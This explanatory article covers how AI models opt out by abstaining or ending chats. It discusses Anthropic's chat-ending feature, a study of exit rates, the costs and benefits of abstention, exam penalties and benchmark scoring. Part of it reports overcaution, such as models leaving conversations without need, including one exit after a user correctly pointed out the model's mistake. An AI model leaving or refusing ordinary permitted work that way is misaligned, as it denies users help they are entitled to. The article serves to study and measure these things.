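A model can also opt out by ending a conversation. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could end chats in its consumer apps in rare cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests. The company developed the feature mainly because it was unsure whether its models have interests that matter morally, and it considered the feature a precaution with little downside.

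Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation, or when the user asks it to. It isn't supposed to end one if someone may be in immediate danger. After Claude ends a chat, the user can't send more messages in it, but can limit the harm from a mistaken exit by starting a new chat straight away or editing an earlier message and continuing from there.

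Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, compared three ways of letting a model leave a conversation. The model could call a tool, write a particular word, or answer an inserted question about whether it wanted to continue. They tested each method by having three small open models continue real conversations between people and other chatbots. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model, the method and the set of conversations.

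The inserted message produced the highest exit rates, but some of those exits were mistakes. Ensign and colleagues examined 8,319 conversations that Qwen2.5-7B left after seeing this message, and 22% were false exits. In some, the user had been asking for translations, so the model treated the question about leaving as another text to translate. In others, the user had forgotten to attach a document, and the model mistook the inserted message for it. Asking the model to confirm its choice caught only 3 of the 1,852 false exits, or 166 if it reasoned first.

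Models were also more likely to exit, perhaps four times as likely, when they took over another model's conversation. After allowing for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimate that the real exit rates would be between 0.06% and 7%. That range is still wide, so the form of the exit and the choice of model matter.

The researchers also wrote 1,630 short requests, most of them harmful, to compare a larger group of models. The wording of the exit mostly changed how often models used it, but the method of offering it also changed which requests they left. With the inserted message, some models favoured whichever answer came first or last. An exit rate from one method therefore isn't enough to tell how much a model "wants" to leave, or even to reliably identify which conversations it would leave.

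The prompts also said that choosing to leave would not affect the conversation. Anthropic's tool ends the chat and comes with instructions to use it sparingly, so these rates don't predict how often Claude uses it.

A model that refuses to write malware can still help the same user with a recipe, but leaving ends the conversation. Up to 13% of the real conversations led to an exit without a refusal. Some exits would annoy ordinary users. Qwen sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake, and discussions of writer's block could also lead to an exit. Ensign and colleagues suggest temporary pauses as a milder alternative. The companion app Auren already uses them and blocks people for longer only after serious or repeated abuse.

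### When an opt-out pays for itself

Abstaining has a downside in most deployed systems, because someone has to check the email or a customer has to wait. The 100-question example from the beginning shows how to weigh this against the errors avoided. The opt-out cut errors from 40 to 14, but it also replaced six correct answers with abstentions, for a total of 32 abstentions.

Let a correct answer be worth 1, an error cost L and each abstention cost r to review. The total value is 60 − 40L under forced choice and 54 − 14L − 32r with the opt-out. The opt-out is therefore better if

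26L > 6 + 32r

Suppose a correctly sorted email saves the shop one minute of staff time and a review takes two. If a wrongly sorted email wastes five minutes, the opt-out prevents 130 minutes of wasted time but adds 70 minutes of staff time, for a net saving of 60 minutes. If a wrongly sorted email wastes only two minutes, the opt-out prevents 52 minutes of wasted time and still adds 70, so the shop should let the model guess.

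| Cost of each review (r) | Opt-out pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 2.69 |

The cost of review also affects when a model should abstain on a single question. The confidence threshold for answering is L ÷ (1 + L) when abstaining costs nothing, and (L − r) ÷ (1 + L) when it costs r. If an error costs 3 (L = 3), a review cost of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 75% to 62.5%. A threshold that works well in a test without review costs may therefore send too many cases to staff.

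The inequality counts only avoided errors as a benefit of the opt-out, but reviewers can also supply answers. In the example, 18 of the 32 abstentions were on questions that had a correct answer. If a reviewer found all 18 answers, the opt-out would gain another 18 points. At a review cost of 1, it would then be worthwhile whenever an error cost more than 0.77, instead of 1.46.

The result also depends on how many questions are unanswerable. If 5 questions in 100 had no right answer, rather than 20, and the model behaved the same way on each type, the opt-out would avoid about 18 errors and produce 25 abstentions. At a review cost of 1, an error would have to cost more than 1.80 for the opt-out to be worthwhile. A developer who tests a system on a set full of unanswerable questions will overestimate how much the option helps ordinary users.

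Reviewers' time may be limited, too. If the shop receives 10,000 emails a day, a 32% abstention rate creates 3,200 reviews. Staff who can check 2,000 a day will fall 1,200 further behind each day, and the cost of each abstention will rise with the delay. If they rush instead and make ten errors in every 32 reviews, the opt-out avoids 16 errors per 100 emails instead of 26. At a review cost of 0.5, an error would have to cost at least 1.38 for the opt-out to be worthwhile, compared with 0.85 for careful reviewers. The shop could reduce the load by sending staff only the abstentions where a mistake would be expensive.

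Users may not accept an abstention. Ensign and colleagues note that people complained when Microsoft's Bing chatbot ended conversations too often, and that users may learn to avoid an exit without changing the behaviour that caused it. Someone who gets "I don't know" can also ask again. Ling and colleagues found, when they repeated their puzzles, that a model that abstains once may give a definite answer the next time. Software that automatically retries after a refusal could therefore replace an abstention with an answer without anyone noticing.

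A more specific opt-out can make it worth asking again. Once the owner who asked about prednisone learns that the dog's weight is missing, they can supply it, and the next answer may be both definite and correct.

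## Whether a test should offer an opt-out

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions with four choices each. Both can answer 60 correctly and can only guess on the other 40. Under forced choice, each should get about 70 right, because about a quarter of the 40 guesses will be correct. If the test adds an "I don't know" option, the more cautious model may choose it for all 40 while the other keeps guessing.

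| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers under forced choice | 70 | 70 |
| Right answers with "I don't know" | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong answers with "I don't know" | 0 | 30 |
| Score with "I don't know", one point off per error | 60 | 40 |

When the test offers an opt-out, the bold model leads by 10 points if the tester counts only right answers, and trails by 20 if each error loses a point. Neither gap reflects a difference in knowledge. A bold model that knew only 54 answers would still get about 65 right by guessing the rest, and would beat the cautious model on accuracy.

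Forced choice removes the effect of caution but not the effect of luck. On a test this short, luck alone would separate the two models by five points or more about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 questions, the typical gap due to luck falls from about four points to about one, but the ten-point gap due to caution stays the same. Asking a model that many questions costs little, so luck is less of a concern in testing models than in testing students.

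### Penalties in human exams

Examiners have long tried to cancel out lucky guesses with a formula:

score = right answers − wrong answers ÷ (k − 1)

where k is the number of choices. With four choices, each error loses a third of a point, so the bold model's 70 right and 30 wrong answers give it 60, the same as the cautious model.

The formula works only for blind guesses. A student who can rule out two of the four choices will guess right half the time and gain an average of a third of a point per guess, while a student with the same knowledge who leaves those questions blank gains nothing. The penalty therefore still rewards willingness to guess.

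The SAT, an American university admissions test, used to have five choices per question and deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong answer. In 2016 the College Board, which runs the test, dropped the penalty and cut the number of choices to four. Students now score higher on average if they answer every question. A student who guesses at random on ten questions gets 2.5 more points, on average, than one who leaves them blank.

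Penalties can also disadvantage whole groups. Katherine Baldiga tested this with SAT history questions in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014). When there was no penalty for wrong answers, everyone answered every question. When each wrong answer lost a quarter of a point and Baldiga presented the task as an SAT, women skipped more questions than men, although she found no difference in their knowledge. People who skipped questions also scored lower than others with the same knowledge. Chile later removed the penalty from its national university entrance exam, and Coffman and Klinowski (2020) found that this reduced a large gender gap in skipped questions. It also narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among the strongest candidates.

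Some medical schools have a practical reason to keep a "don't know" option in progress tests. Students from every year take the same exam, set at the level of a graduating doctor, so first-year students can't answer most of it. Forcing them to guess would add a lot of noise. In *The don't know option in progress testing* (2015), Ravesloot and colleagues gave 337 trainee radiologists two matched tests, one with the option and a penalty for errors, and one with neither.

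The test with the option gave more reliable scores, but those scores measured more than knowledge. Scores on the test without the option explained 27% of the variation in them, and how often people chose "don't know", including a difference between men and women, explained another 8%. The examiner therefore has to choose between random error from luck, which shrinks as the test gets longer, and systematic error from caution, which does not.

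### What "don't know" hides in political quizzes

Political scientists have argued about the same problem in surveys of political knowledge. In a series of papers beginning in 1999, Jeffery Mondak argued that a question inviting "don't know" measures both knowledge and willingness to guess. Someone who is fairly sure who the chief justice is but doesn't like to guess gets the same score as someone who has no idea. He recommended discouraging "don't know" replies. He and Mary Anderson estimated in 2004 that about half of the gap between men's and women's scores came from men's greater willingness to guess.

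If Mondak was right that "don't know" hides knowledge, people who are discouraged from saying it should do better than chance on the questions they would have skipped. Suppose 40% of people answer a three-choice question correctly and 30% say "don't know". If that 30% then choose an answer instead and the correct share rises to 50%, the extra ten points are what blind guessing would add. A rise to 60% would suggest that about half of them had known the answer.

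In *"Don't Know" Means "Don't Know"* (2011), Luskin and Bullock used two national surveys to test the effect of discouraging "don't know" replies. On questions with listed answers, correct answers rose a lot, but lucky guesses explained most of the increase. On open questions, where guessing is harder, the increase was real but small. Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008) found that people who first said "don't know" did no better than chance when an interviewer asked for their best guess.

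These results are strong evidence against the idea that the public knows much more about politics than surveys suggest. They don't refute Mondak's point about comparisons between people. Even if "don't know" hides no knowledge, people who guess will tend to outscore equally knowledgeable people who choose "don't know", because some guesses are right. A survey can therefore be roughly accurate about the public as a whole and still exaggerate the difference between two groups.

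Language models show both patterns. When forced to answer, the commercial models that Ling and colleagues tested did only moderately better than chance, while the small model that Rath had trained on "unknown" examples had been declining most of the science questions it could answer correctly. A tester can't tell which pattern a model follows without running the test both with and without the opt-out.

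### How AA-Omniscience scores abstention

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, offers an opt-out in its knowledge test and deducts points for errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each requires a short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. There is no list of choices, so the opt-out is an instruction in the prompt for the model to make clear if it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

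A second model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a reply states that it doesn't know but names two possible answers, it counts as not attempted, even if one of them is right. The main score is

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

A wrong answer loses as many points as a correct answer gains, so answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. But the prompt doesn't state this scoring rule, although Kalai and colleagues recommend that tests do so. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure is following the prompt reasonably, but its score will be lower as a result.

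A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 models in 2025. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point per error, which would lower the threshold to 33%. A model that answered everything and got half right would then score 25 instead of zero.

The test's second measure is easier to misread:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

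The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, so it doesn't show how often the model is wrong overall. A model with 90 right answers, nine wrong ones and one abstention has a hallucination rate of 90%, although it gave a wrong answer to only 9% of the questions.

The article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* made this mistake when it described the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reported 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These can't both be shares of all questions, because they add up to 142%. The model gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it didn't get right, or about 40% of all questions, which fits its net score of 13.

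In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with a 3,000-question version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. That autumn, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on net score and Claude Fable 5.1 first on accuracy. The page gives both models' net scores, Fable's accuracy and Carbon's hallucination rate. The other figures in the table are approximate because they were calculated from these.

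| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% |
| Incorrect | 22% | 5% |
| Partially correct or not attempted | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Fable had the highest accuracy of any model, but its hallucination rate was about six times Carbon's. The rate was high because Fable tried almost every question and there were few it didn't get right. Only about a quarter of its full answers were wrong.

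A low rate can be just as misleading. In the original test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26%, and Jackson and colleagues grouped it with the more reliable models. But its accuracy was 16%, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which means more than half of its full answers were false.

The choice between Fable and Carbon depends on how many points an error loses. With one point off per error, Carbon wins by eight points. With the half-point deduction that Jackson and colleagues suggested, Fable would score about 57 and Carbon about 56. With no deduction, Fable would win by nine.

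Other recent results also show that accuracy and the hallucination rate can change independently. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's accuracy was also four points higher, so it was not just giving up right answers to abstain more. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was second to Claude Fable 5.2 on accuracy in November. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the autumn leaderboard, at 4%, but a model that never answered would get 0%.

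In Artificial Analysis' overall index for ranking models, accuracy on the test counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The index doesn't use the net score.

This changes when a model should guess. Suppose a model gives 50 right answers and 25 wrong ones and abstains 25 times, which scores 7.5 points on the index. Replacing one abstention with a right answer adds about 0.05 points, and replacing it with a wrong one subtracts 0.10. Guessing therefore raises the expected index score only if the model is more than about 67% likely to be right, whereas the threshold for the net score is 50%. The index's threshold also depends on the model's other answers. With 60 right, four wrong and 36 abstentions, it would be about 59%.

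In some of the firm's other tests, an opt-out can never improve the main score. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, an agent can abandon a task as impossible. An abandoned task scores zero, the same as a submission that contains a serious invention, so the best strategy for the main score is to always submit something. The firm reports invented claims separately, and abandoned tasks don't count in that measure.

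### Building a test step by step

A tester with 1,000 multiple-choice questions could compare formats as follows.

Whether to offer an opt-out depends on what the test is meant to measure. Forced choice is usually best for measuring a model's knowledge. To predict a model's behavior in a product that passes abstentions to staff, the test should use the product's own opt-out and weight errors and staff reviews by their actual consequences. A test of whether a model can detect bad questions has to include some. If errors lose points, the prompt should state how many. Otherwise, the score depends partly on how cautious the model is when the penalty is unstated.

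Next, the tester runs every question with and without the option, in separate conversations. The rest of the prompt should stay the same, since Ling and colleagues' logic prompts show how easily an instruction can change along with the list of answers. The model's forced answers to the questions it abstained on then show how much it knew but didn't report when it had the option.

The test also needs questions for which abstaining is correct. The easiest way to make them is to replace the right answer with another wrong one, as Madhusudhan and colleagues did. Deleting the right answer without replacing it would shorten the list and reveal the change. The wording of the opt-out also has to be true of these questions.

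Someone still has to check that no other choice is defensible. Eltahir and colleagues had three models look for alternative answers in their pooled lists, and at least two models flagged 113 of the 1,500 questions (7.5%). The questions should also resemble those the model will face in use. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 17% of the unanswerable questions about long articles, but 54% of those about medical images. The proportion of unanswerable questions seems to matter less. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, raising it from 20% to 80% changed the false-answer rate by only eight percentage points.

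The fourth step is to vary the position and wording of the option. Five positions and three wordings make 15 combinations. The tester doesn't need to run every question in all of them, because giving each question one combination at random spreads the effects evenly across the test. But each position then gets only about 200 questions per run, so a difference of less than about ten points between two positions could easily be chance. Detecting small position effects, such as the one Han found, takes more runs or a separate experiment.

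The tester should then repeat the whole test. Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models ten times, found that the overall score hardly changed, and decided that one run was enough. That is reasonable for a net score over thousands of questions, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. It isn't enough for claims about particular questions, because Rath found that some models changed many of their "unknown" answers between identical runs.

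Software that extracts answers from the replies can introduce errors too. A common fallback is to record the first A, B or C that appears anywhere in a reply. Rath calculates that this would have distorted up to 91% of the answers he extracted from the worst-affected models, almost always by recording an A. A person should read a sample of replies from every model, especially those the software couldn't match to an option.

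Finally, the report should give false answers and false abstentions separately, along with accuracy. In *Know2Guess* (2026), Qwen3-8B abstained on every question that called for it, but also on 36% of the questions it should have answered. Qwen3.5-9B did much better overall, abstaining on 92% and 6% respectively. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 67% of the replies were refusals on policy grounds, and counting those as "I don't know" would overstate how well the model recognizes gaps in its knowledge.

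Models with the same accuracy can also differ widely in how often they answer unanswerable questions. In Eltahir and colleagues' pooled format, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both got 75% of the answerable questions right, but Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 28% of the unanswerable ones and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70%.

| Step | Replies needed | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to measure | None | Agreeing on how bad an error is |
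| Run with and without the option | 2,000 | Checking that the prompts otherwise match |
| Add versions without a right answer | 1,000 more | Checking that the remaining choices are wrong |
| Vary position and wording at random | None | Small effects are harder to detect |
| Run everything three times | 6,000 more | Reading samples of the replies |
| Report the two errors separately | None | No single ranking of models |

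The total is 9,000 replies. Running the opt-out versions in all 15 combinations would raise it to 93,000, which is hard to justify for most purposes.

### When forced choice is better

Many testers need only the 1,000 forced-choice replies. If they want to compare knowledge and every question lists a right answer, an opt-out mainly adds differences in caution. This matters most when a developer compares versions of the same model, because training can change how often a model abstains without changing what it knows. For example, a developer who tested Rath's models only with an opt-out would conclude that the "unknown" examples had destroyed their knowledge of science.

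Forced choice is also better when the score has no penalty for errors, because abstaining can then only lower the score. A tester who doesn't want to choose a penalty should leave out the opt-out.

Some decisions also leave no useful way to abstain. If a clinic has to see patients in some order, a model that ranks two equally urgent cases can't leave both unranked. Doing nothing is sometimes a real choice, as when a doctor decides to wait before treating someone, but then the test should list it as a substantive answer that can be right or wrong.

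A tester who uses forced choice can still reduce the effect of luck by adding more choices. With ten choices instead of four, a model that guesses on 40 questions gains about four points rather than ten. Eltahir and colleagues' pooled lists add choices without requiring new answers, since five questions about the same article share 20 choices. When every right answer was on the list, pooling lowered accuracy by three points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and by 24 for Qwen2.5-7B. When Eltahir and colleagues filled the lists with unrelated wrong answers instead, accuracy rose above the ordinary multiple-choice level, so the length of the lists didn't cause the drop. The weaker models had apparently earned many of their points by ruling out a few poor choices. That is partial knowledge rather than luck, so removing it makes sense only if the tester wants to measure whether a model can recognise the answer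 without ruling out others.
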